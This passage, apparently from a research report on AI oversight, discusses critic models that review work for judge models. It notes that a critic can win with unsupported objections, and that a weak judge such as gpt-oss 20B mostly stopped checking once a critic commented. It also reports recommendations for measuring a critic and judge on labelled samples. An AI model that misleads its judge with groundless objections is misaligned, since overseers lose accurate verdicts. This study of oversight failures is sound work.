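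False alarms can also cause misses, for example when developers stop reading the critic's reports. Kenton and colleagues' results with a weak judge suggest that a critic that wins with unsupported objections also makes the judge's verdicts less accurate overall. The argument for tolerating false alarms is therefore strongest when the judge tends to accept the work it reviews and checks the objections it receives. It is much weaker for a judge like gpt-oss 20B, which mostly stopped checking once a critic had commented.

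Users can measure how well a particular judge and critic work together before relying on them. Elasky and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking the false-alarm rate on work known to be good.
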